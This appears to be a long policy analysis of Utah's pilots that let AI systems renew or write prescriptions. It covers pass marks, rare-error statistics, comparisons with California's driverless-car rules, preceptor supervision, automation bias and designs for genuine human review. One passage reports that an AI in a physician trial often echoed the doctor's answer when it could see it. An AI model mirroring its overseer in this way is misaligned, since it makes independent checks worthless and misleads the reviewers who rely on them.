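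The office's best argument is that people already renew prescriptions with limited information. Covering doctors often approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah also lets a pharmacist, or even an intern like Ruth, dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission if the drug is non-controlled and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill can cover 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The comparison is fair for a patient about to run out, but weaker for someone who renews through the AI for a year. The office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term conditions, which are what Doctronic treats.

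According to the memo, Doctronic's terms of service also required patients to accept that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It was right to do so, because the terms would otherwise have largely undermined the state's promise that patients could still sue.

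### The medical board asks the state to stop

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it went live. The members argued that a refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep renewing without these checks could spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

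The board's chair, Alan Smith, is both a pharmacist and a doctor. He told reporters that many of his patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. He also recalled officials telling the board, in effect, "no, you don't have a say in it" (Tribune Chronicle, 2026). The newspaper reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the program.

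The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explained that a licensed physician still approved every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks the questions a doctor would, and that the office could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It also criticised the board for writing its letter outside a public meeting.

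The state's reason is good enough for phase one, when a physician approved every renewal. Stopping the pilot then would have protected few patients, unless the physicians were approving too readily. But the board was mainly worried about what would happen once physicians no longer approved renewals first, and the state didn't address that in its reply. The state promised that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two but didn't say how much agreement would be enough. Its threat to cancel the pilot over missed benchmarks is also hard to assess because the contract gives no numbers.

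The board has the stronger argument about consultation. The state signed the contract about ten weeks before it announced the pilot, which was plenty of time to tell the board. Under the contract, Doctronic's benchmark results go to the state medical board, so officials evidently expected the board to have some role. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and invited it to review data and comment on future proposals.

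### Where the pilots stand

Doctronic was still in phase one in July, seven months after the launch, and said it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. If the 250-patient limit kept it there, it had averaged little more than one new patient a day. The state may also have held it back while working on the changes to the drug list. The original contract ran for 12 months from October 2025, with an option to extend it once by up to 12 more.

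Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. On 5 October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved Nolla Health's service, which lets an AI write a patient's first prescription for acne. The service costs from $4.99 a month, and it too has three stages of physician review. On 9 October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed four companies, Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

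Acne is rarely dangerous, so it is a sensible condition to try this on. But in Doctronic's renewals, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, while Nolla's AI has to make the diagnosis and choose the treatment. Nolla's reviewers will therefore need to check whether the patient has acne at all, and they can't use good results from Doctronic's renewals to estimate how often the AI gets that wrong.

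## How much supervised practice is enough

Ruth needs 1,740 supervised hours before she can become a pharmacist in Utah. Physicians must review 250 requests handled by Legion Health's AI before it can send renewals to the pharmacy without waiting for their check, and another 1,000 before they check only a sample. Ruth's hours and the AI's reviews have different purposes, although the difference in time makes Utah seem far stricter with her. A physician could probably review 250 short requests in a few days.

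### Why pharmacy counts hours

Ruth's hours are mainly for learning. Suppose that in her second week on a ward she approves a blood-pressure drug without noticing that the patient's kidney test is overdue. Her preceptor points it out, and from then on she checks the date of the test. Another month on the ward will probably make her better even if nobody grades it, so requiring hours is reasonable, if crude.

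A deployed model usually doesn't learn this way. Training sets the numbers that determine its answers, and they stay the same until the developer retrains it. If it overlooks an overdue kidney test on Monday, it will probably overlook a similar one on Friday, unless the developer has changed the model or the rules around it. Reviewing 250 of its decisions measures how safe it already is without making it safer.

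The people around the AI do learn during supervised practice. The developer can use reviewers' corrections to improve the next version, but the cases already reviewed then come from a version no longer in use. Staff also need practice. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians often ignored the AI's warnings until someone coached them.

For measuring an AI's performance, the number and mix of cases matter much more than the time they take. If an AI sees a thousand healthy 45-year-olds who each take one tablet a day, reviewers may learn little from the last 900 that they didn't learn from the first 100, because a model tends to handle similar cases in similar ways.

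### What a limit of four disagreements can show

The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Passing depends partly on luck, because a poor system may happen to get easy patients.

The true disagreement rate, *p*, is the share of decisions that physicians would dispute if they could review an unlimited number of similar requests. If the requests are independent, the chance of exactly *k* disagreements in 250 is C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* requests out of 250. The chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for zero to four disagreements. The same method works for the next 1,000 requests, where the limit is nine disagreements.

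| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 4% | 3% | Almost none | Almost none |

The 250-request stage is a reasonable use of a few days' work because it nearly always stops a system whose decisions physicians dispute 4% of the time. About one system in eight would pass with a 3% dispute rate, which is roughly the rate that remained for Doctronic's AI after a second physician reviewed the disputed cases. The next 1,000 requests would almost certainly expose such a system, but by then pharmacies would be filling its prescriptions before a physician had reviewed them.

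These odds assume a single attempt. If a company could put the same 3% system through the first stage three times, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. The state's fact sheet doesn't limit attempts, although Utah has proposed a limit for people who keep failing the pharmacy examination. A company should get a fresh count after fixing a fault, but rerunning an unchanged program only gives it another chance of getting easier patients.

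### Errors too rare to turn up

An agreement rate gives a minor disagreement over a missing blood test the same weight as a prescription renewal that puts someone in hospital. A regulator would hope to see no serious errors, but it is easy to read too much into their absence.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn the "rule of three", which the statistician James Hanley helped to publish in 1983. If none of *n* patients has had the event, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*. The rule holds because an AI that makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* cases without one. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a system with a higher error rate would probably have made a serious error by then.

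After 250 cases with no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At a service that handles 500 renewals a day, that would be six serious errors a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000, or one serious error every 20 days at that service, takes about 30,000 cases without one. If Legion's AI got through both of its stages without a serious error, its 1,250 cases would rule out only rates above about 1 in 400.

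Reviewing only a random sample builds this evidence slowly. If physicians at the same service reviewed 5% of renewals, they would need more than three years to review 30,000, compared with 60 days if they reviewed them all.

A single serious error raises the number of cases needed. Cook (2023), in *First time seeing a rare event*, calculates that the upper limit on the serious error rate then rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a target of 1 in 10,000 would take 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. A company would therefore have a strong incentive to classify its only serious error as a minor one. The regulator should define "serious" before the first patient signs up, and someone outside the company should apply the definition.

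The rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose an AI has 250 error-free cases in each of nine drug classes. An error rate of 1.2% is possible in any one class, but very unlikely in all nine. If patients request the classes equally often, the 2,250 error-free cases together give the whole service an upper limit of about 0.13%. The same paper warns against mixing methods in comparisons. A regulator who compared the AI's upper limit with doctors' average error rate would make the AI look worse than the evidence justifies.

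### Rare patients and inconsistent reviewers

Even if the upper limit on the serious-error rate is low for the whole service, the rate could be high for some groups of patients. Doctronic's first 250 requests might include only six or seven for drugs that prevent blood clots. Even with no serious errors in seven cases, the true rate for those drugs could be as high as 35%. Some dangerous combinations of illness and drug are rarer still. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular combination, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 patients has it.

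A regulator could deal with this by setting a quota for each high-risk group. It might require 300 cases without a serious error, enough to rule out a serious-error rate above 1%, and keep physician approval in place for that group until the AI reaches the quota. ACPE similarly requires students to spend time in four named settings. For combinations too rare for a quota, experts would have to write test cases. These tests can't show what happens when a patient forgets to mention an ulcer, but 250 renewals probably wouldn't show it either.

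Disagreement between reviewers is a different problem, because every disagreement with a reviewer counts as the AI's error under the pass mark. In Doctronic's results, the second physician sided with the AI on about two-thirds of the renewals the first questioned, so the two physicians differed on at least 6% of all the renewals the AI recommended. If an AI made exactly the decisions the second physician would have made, and the first physician reviewed them, it would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing Legion's first stage.

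Renewing an antidepressant may be more clear-cut than renewing one of Doctronic's 192 drugs, so Legion's reviewers may agree with one another more often. The state could check this cheaply by having two physicians judge the same few hundred requests without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. If they agreed on only 95%, a pass mark of 98% would make no sense, and an AI might reach it because its reviewers were going along with its answers. A better standard would require the AI to disagree with physicians no more often than they disagree with each other, and would set a separate limit for serious errors.

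### How California stages permits for driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars have had to decide how much supervised testing to require before removing the human driver. California adopted new rules in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. A company must test with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department requires at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

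Besides setting a test distance, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to test throughout the "operational design domain", meaning the roads and conditions in which the car is supposed to drive itself. The company must also list common conditions that the car can't handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones. A company that already has a permit generally has to drive another 25,000 test miles to change those conditions.

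The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* also requires safety drivers to have held a valid licence for the past three years, have a nearly clean driving record and complete the company's training.

These distances are far too short to prove that a car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. California's combined minimum of 100,000 miles is too short even to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. If nobody were hurt in those miles, the car could still be injuring people about 39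 times as often, based on the reported injury rate that Kalra and Paddock use.

The mileage minimum therefore mainly keeps out cars that are plainly not ready, and Legion's 250 requests do much the same for AI. Testimony from RAND makes a similar point about a driving test, which could show that a car has basic skills but not how safely it would perform. California also requires a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe. The DMV evaluates it and can bring in outside experts to help. The DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Utah could also ask for a safety case, in which the companies would have to explain why they expect their AI to be safe with patients the reviewers haven't seen.

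### What 271 million miles did and didn't show

The best evidence about driverless cars came after companies had removed the driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo compares their record on ordinary streets with that of human drivers in the same areas, and finds 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer serious crashes. That is about three serious crashes instead of the 58 human drivers would have had.

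Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and published its data. In an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the road safety research institute IIHS also found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

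Even so, Waymo considers its mileage too low to draw conclusions about deaths. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo's total also includes miles driven by older versions of its software.

Waymo had trouble on freeways despite its record on city streets, and it had driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison. In November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones in May, and the fixes that followed hadn't solved the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*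 (2026).

The Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

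Clinical AI could easily have the same problem. An AI that has handled 100,000 renewals of blood-pressure tablets well may have seen very few patients who had just left hospital with a changed prescription. A minimum number of miles doesn't guarantee that a car will meet a particular number of construction closures, so a better rule would count the closures, and for clinical AI it would count the recently discharged patients.

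The DMV also acted before anyone was hurt, because it treated driving into a work zone as a warning in itself. Regulators of clinical AI should likewise act when an AI approves a renewal despite an overdue test or an unanswered question about bleeding. These lapses are much more common than the injuries they cause, so a few hundred cases can show whether an AI is prone to them. However, an AI could avoid every lapse on the list and still hurt patients in a way nobody had thought to count.

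Driverless cars are easier to judge than prescriptions in one respect, because people usually notice a crash at once, while kidney damage from an unsuitable drug can take months to show. But federal rules require companies to report crashes and not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. Regulators of clinical AI should avoid this gap by requiring companies to report how many cases their systems have handled, along with how many went wrong.

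Some people would rather not wait for so much evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) discusses the possibility that cars allowed on the road early would improve faster and save more lives overall, but also that a crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry. Faster improvement is a weaker reason to end supervision early for prescription renewals, because a developer can learn as much from a mistake that a physician stopped as from one that reached a patient, except about harms that appear only after the patient takes the drug.

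### Releasing one task at a time

The other option is to end supervision task by task, once the AI has shown that it can do each one, instead of setting a single number. Pharmacy schools already judge students this way with entrustable professional activities, but Ruth still has to complete all 1,740 hours however quickly she earns her preceptors' trust. The case for a fixed period is weaker for AI because it doesn't improve just by waiting.

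In Utah, an AI might start renewing common blood-pressure drugs on its own after 3,000 cases without a serious error, which would rule out a serious-error rate above 1 in 1,000. Blood thinner renewals would stay under review until the AI had completed enough of those without a serious error too. Some rarely requested drugs might never reach enough cases, but a physician could keep approving those renewals without much effort. The regulator could also withdraw permission for one task without stopping the rest, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

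Releasing tasks separately has some problems of its own:

- **Lucky passes multiply.** Suppose an AI has a true disagreement rate of 3% on each of 20 tasks, and every task has Legion's 250-request test. It would pass two or three of them by luck.
- **Companies may stop at a good moment.** A company that can choose when to end the count will end it after a good run. The regulator should fix the checkpoints in advance, for example at 1,000 and 3,000 cases.
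- **Patients don't come one task at a time.** A woman who asks for her blood-pressure tablets may also take a blood thinner. The AI must recognise that she is outside its permission even though the drug she wants is on its list, so the regulator should define tasks by type of patient as well as by drug.

Calendar time still matters for harms that are slow to appear. Doctronic's renewals last up to 90 days, so a review that ended the day after the last renewal would miss most of the drugs' effects. A sensible rule would require a set number of cases and then a few months of follow-up on those patients, during which the AI could keep seeing new patients under supervision.

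### The data that would justify a number

A regulator can't calculate how many cases to require until it knows how often doctors make serious errors when they renew the same drugs for similar patients. An independent panel could estimate this by reviewing a large random sample of ordinary renewals and checking what happened to the patients. The regulator would also need to know how often each high-risk group asks for renewals, and how often two careful physicians disagree.

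Suppose the panel found that doctors make a serious error in 1 of every 2,000 blood-pressure renewals. By the rule of three, an AI would need 6,000 cases without a serious error to show that it was no worse, or about 9,400 cases if it made one. But even an AI that made serious errors half as often as doctors would have only a 22% chance of getting through 6,000 cases without one. To have a roughly 80% chance of showing that this AI was safer than doctors, the regulator would need to plan for about 40,000 cases and allow a dozen serious errors.

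An AI ten times as safe as doctors would have a 74% chance of completing 6,000 cases without an error, so a safer system could usually finish much sooner. The regulator could reasonably require fewer cases where errors do little harm, as with vitamin E, or where patients would otherwise go without their tablets. It should publish the error rate it would accept in these situations so that people can object to it.

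Utah would have to measure the doctors' error rate only once for each group of drugs, and could then hold every company that renews those drugs to the same standard. It could start measuring before the next pilot begins, because the sample would come from renewals doctors have already written.

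## Whether supervisors catch mistakes

If an AI gets through 30,000 renewals with no recorded serious error, it may have made none, or the reviewers may have missed them. If reviewers notice only 60% of serious errors, those 30,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 18,000 cases in which every serious error would be caught. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the serious error rate of 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Careless review also makes a pass mark easier to reach. If physicians should dispute 4% of an AI's decisions, and do, it has about a 3% chance of passing Legion's first 250 requests. If they notice only half of its bad decisions, that chance rises to 44%.

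### Too few preceptors

Pharmacy schools have relied on supervisors for much longer and have often struggled to find enough good ones. When Thailand quadrupled its practice hours, the number of qualified preceptors stayed the same, according to Chanakit and colleagues. "Every faculty is competing," one academic told them. Thai schools set up a programme to train more preceptors, but most interviewees thought it wasn't enough.

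American clinical pharmacists had feared the same shortage in the 1990s, but today's preceptors mostly say they can cope. In AACP's *Preceptor Survey 2025 National Summary Report* (2025), 97.8% of respondents said their site had an appropriate number of students per preceptor, and 91% said their school's training for preceptors was effective. However, only 4,597 of the 26,432 preceptors invited replied, and the survey didn't reach pharmacists who had refused to take students. About 60% of respondents taught students from at least two schools, so a school that appears to have enough preceptors may be sharing them with another school.

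Sites also differ in what they teach. *Community Pharmacies Face Critical Sustainability Challenges in the United States* (2026) links pharmacy closures to poor reimbursement and warns against rotations that put the pharmacy's immediate needs ahead of the student's education. Ruth could spend 160 hours in such a pharmacy mostly counting tablets. The Lebanese International University acknowledges in *Experiential Education in Pharmacy Curriculum* that its sites vary in capacity and quality. It gives each student a second preceptor from the faculty to make up for weak supervision on site.

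### Reluctance to fail a student

A preceptor who notices that Ruth isn't ready may still pass her. Advanced rotations are the last requirement before graduation, so failing one can delay a student's career and start a long dispute. *The Preceptors’ Toolkit for Working with Struggling Pharmacy Students* (Mnatzaganian, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that preceptors often feel unprepared to deal with failing students, and that those who teach difficult students have higher rates of burnout. Privacy law can also stop a school from telling a preceptor how Ruth did on her last rotation, so several preceptors in a row might each give her the benefit of the doubt.

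Nobody knows how often this happens in pharmacy. Mnatzaganian and colleagues found little research on students who fall below the minimum standard, so they had to use a figure from medicine. Up to 28% of medical students have had some kind of difficult situation in training, but that includes much more than incompetence.

Reviewers can reject an AI's decisions without upsetting a student, but they may have to answer to their employer for it, as Doctronic's own physicians would.

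### Testing the preceptors in Cairo

The Children's Cancer Hospital in Egypt tested its preceptors before giving them PharmD students. The hospital was starting a PharmD with the University of Colorado, and none of its likely preceptors had the degree. *Advancing Pharm. D. Training in Egypt through a Structured Preceptor Development Program* (Patel, Malhotra and Saseen, 2020) describes a five-day course that three Colorado teachers ran in 2017 for 28 pharmacists, whom the hospital had picked for their success with bachelor's students.

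Each pharmacist had to write a plan for improving as a preceptor, write a rotation syllabus, and assess imaginary students in written cases. The pass mark was 70% on each task. Sixteen of the 28 passed all three, and the Colorado teachers then mentored them online for ten months.

So 43% of the people the hospital considered promising didn't qualify. Eight of the 12 who missed out hadn't handed in a syllabus, which may reflect their workload more than their judgement. The paper also doesn't test whether the chosen 16 assessed real students more accurately. But making supervisors judge cases with known answers is a good idea, and it would be easy to copy for AI. A regulator could give would-be reviewers 100 old renewals, some with a known fault, and hire only those who found most of the faults.

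### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. A reviewer might approve a renewal because the AI recommended it, or miss an overdue kidney test because the AI didn't flag it.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others,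 and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap in those cases was probably about twice the overall gap. But the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap comes from help that the first group didn't get. A third group without AI would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did.

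Experience offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A supervised deployment period could easily recreate these conditions, because reviewers of a fairly good AI will see a long run of correct decisions before the first bad one.

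Showing the AI's sources can make physicians less likely to catch its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Most reviewers might approve a bad renewal if the AI cited a real guideline for it.

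Doctors also make the opposite mistake of giving AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who did this. An AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but giving them its readings produced no average improvement.

All of these were experiments on stored or written cases. A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists were copying an AI's assessments into their notes and found none. However, the researchers hadn't planted any errors for the specialists to catch.

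### AI alone and AI with a doctor

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early comparison, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. In a later trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, but physicians using it took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

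Perhaps the doctors used the tool badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 built to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The paper reports the score for the AI alone as 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract. The differences between the AI alone and the two assisted groups were small enough to be due to chance. Better design seems to have closed most of the gap, but it didn't put the doctors ahead of the AI.

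Advocates of autonomy cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which covers many fields besides medicine. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. So adding AI to a person usually improves performance more than adding a person to AI hurts it. This is a good reason to give doctors AI, but it does little to justify requiring a doctor's approval before any AI can act.

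The figures that Chanda and colleagues publish allow a more direct test. They imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done better by accepting every answer than by using their judgement. Here is what that judgement did:

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
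| Effect of having the physician | 67 right answers lost | 31 wrong answers put right |

This supports the JAMA argument that requiring a human check makes good AI worse. But the physicians were giving their own best answers to multiple-choice questions, where every mistake counts the same, while a reviewer in a pilot like Utah's only has to stop dangerous renewals.

A clinician working with AI sometimes does better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity. About 85% of the ratings for AI drafts that a physician had revised were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for physicians' own text and 53% for unrevised AI text. Revising a draft gives the doctor a chance to add something, which approving a renewal mostly doesn't. Wang, Zhang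 and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the trials and concluded that a clinician with AI doesn't always do better than AI alone, and that the evidence is still very uncertain.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer all day may get worse at finding her own. The evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI. The endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers observed ordinary practice, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find.

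A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were about the same, so they hadn't learned anything lasting from it either. The experienced group's rate barely changed. However, three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the trial can't rule out a modest loss.

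*Reply to Henry and East* also reports no loss of skill in the research team's own long-term study, and argues that the studies differ too much to settle the question. Possible loss of skill is therefore a reason to keep testing reviewers, but the evidence does not yet justify assuming that they will fail. Prescription review may also differ from endoscopy, because an endoscopist using AI still has to look at the whole bowel, while a reviewer can approve a renewal without opening the record.

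### How to make the check real

Reviewers should be independent of the developer. The regulator, or a body it appoints, should choose them and decide whether they keep the job.

Supervisors should also write down their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The drawback is that Everett and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But supervised deployment is meant to measure the AI, and a reviewer who has already seen its answer doesn't provide an independent check. A sensible procedure would lock in the reviewer's first answer, then show her the AI's and let her make the final decision with both in front of her.

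The AI mustn't see her answer either, because if it echoed her, their agreement rate would be worthless. In the Everett trial, the AI was supposed to reason independently but often echoed the doctor. Its diagnoses fully matched the doctor's first three in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

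A regulator can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by planting errors for them to find. Suppose it adds 50 invented requests, each with a serious fault, to a queue of real ones. If reviewers catch 40, their catch rate is 80%. If they also find 20 real faults, the likely total is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25, so they missed about five. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The invented faults also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. A regulator that repeated the test every few months would notice if reviewers were losing skill or interest.

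A second doctor reviewing the same cases gives another estimate without invented patients. If two doctors who can't see each other's answers each find 20 faults, and 16 are the same, the second has found 80% of the faults the first found. That again suggests a total of 25, and the two together have found 24. The estimate is optimistic because doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases. It also works only if the second doctor sees the cases the first approved as well as those the first disputed.

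Whether supervisors catch mistakes also depends on what the screen shows them. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify. For a prescription renewal, that means showing the date and result of the last kidney test and leaving out the AI's reasons for considering the drug safe.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such a warning. In it, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The light would be dangerous if all the models made the same mistake, because a green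 signal would encourage the reviewer to relax.

### How many hours review takes

If a reviewer spends three minutes on each case, the early stages of a pilot like Utah's take very little time:

| What reviewers check | Cases | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 250 | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Second stage | 1,000 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| A 10% sample of 100,000 renewals | 10,000 | 500 hours | 1,000 hours |
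| All 100,000 renewals | 100,000 | 5,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Three minutes is probably too short for a reviewer who has to reach her own decision first. But even at six minutes a case, two readers could finish the first stage in a combined 50 hours. A company that wants to treat a whole state can manage that, so it has no good excuse for a cursory check then.

Checking everything for years is much harder, partly because of the hours and partly because serious errors may be rare. If the AI makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, a reviewer will work for an average of 50 hours between serious errors, and most people would start to skim. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026, The Lancet) argues that human review often becomes quick approval for reasons like this. Planted errors help here as well, because planting one in every 50 cases would give the reviewer something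 to find about every two and a half hours.

Sampling makes the review hours manageable but protects few patients directly. Of the 100 serious errors in those 100,000 renewals, a 10% sample would contain about ten, and reviewers with an 80% catch rate would find eight. The other 90 would already have gone to the pharmacy unchecked. An article in STAT compares this kind of monitoring to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office. A random sample is a bit better than that, since reviewers check one renewal in ten whether or not anyone has reported a problem. From eight errors, the regulator could estimate that the total was probably between about 40 and 200, which is enough to see whether something has gone badly wrong.

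The regulator could get more from the same 500 hours by focusing on the riskiest renewals and sampling the others. If 2,000 of the renewals were for blood thinners, reviewers could check all of those in 100 hours and spend the other 400 on a random 8,000 of the rest. Another option is to let the AI choose which cases need a human. The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed this for X-rays, with AI reading the ones it is confident about and doctors reading the rest. This is efficient, but somebody still has to sample the confident cases, because an AI with no record of a patient's ulcer will be confident about renewing her blood thinner.

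### A result that would decide it

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). If that check does more harm than good, it affects many more patients than those in Utah.

A supervised deployment period could test this without leaving any patient unprotected. For each renewal, the system would store the AI's proposed decision and the reviewer's final one. An independent panel would then review only the cases where the two differed, since in the rest the patient would have got the same treatment either way. Without knowing which decision was whose, the panel would judge which one would have harmed the patient and how badly. If reviewers changed 2% of 100,000 renewals, the panel would have 2,000 cases to judge.

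Suppose the panel found that reviewers had prevented 30 serious errors and caused 10, counting patients who ran out of tablets while they waited. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 450 tries, so the state should keep the check for those drugs. If the reviewers had prevented 12 and caused 10, there would be no clear evidence that their 5,000 hours of work had helped. If they had clearly caused more errors than they prevented, Emanuel and his co-authors would be right about that task.

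The reviewers in this test would need good conditions, with enough time and regular planted errors. If doctors who spent 20 seconds on each case did badly, that would only be evidence against 20-second reviews.

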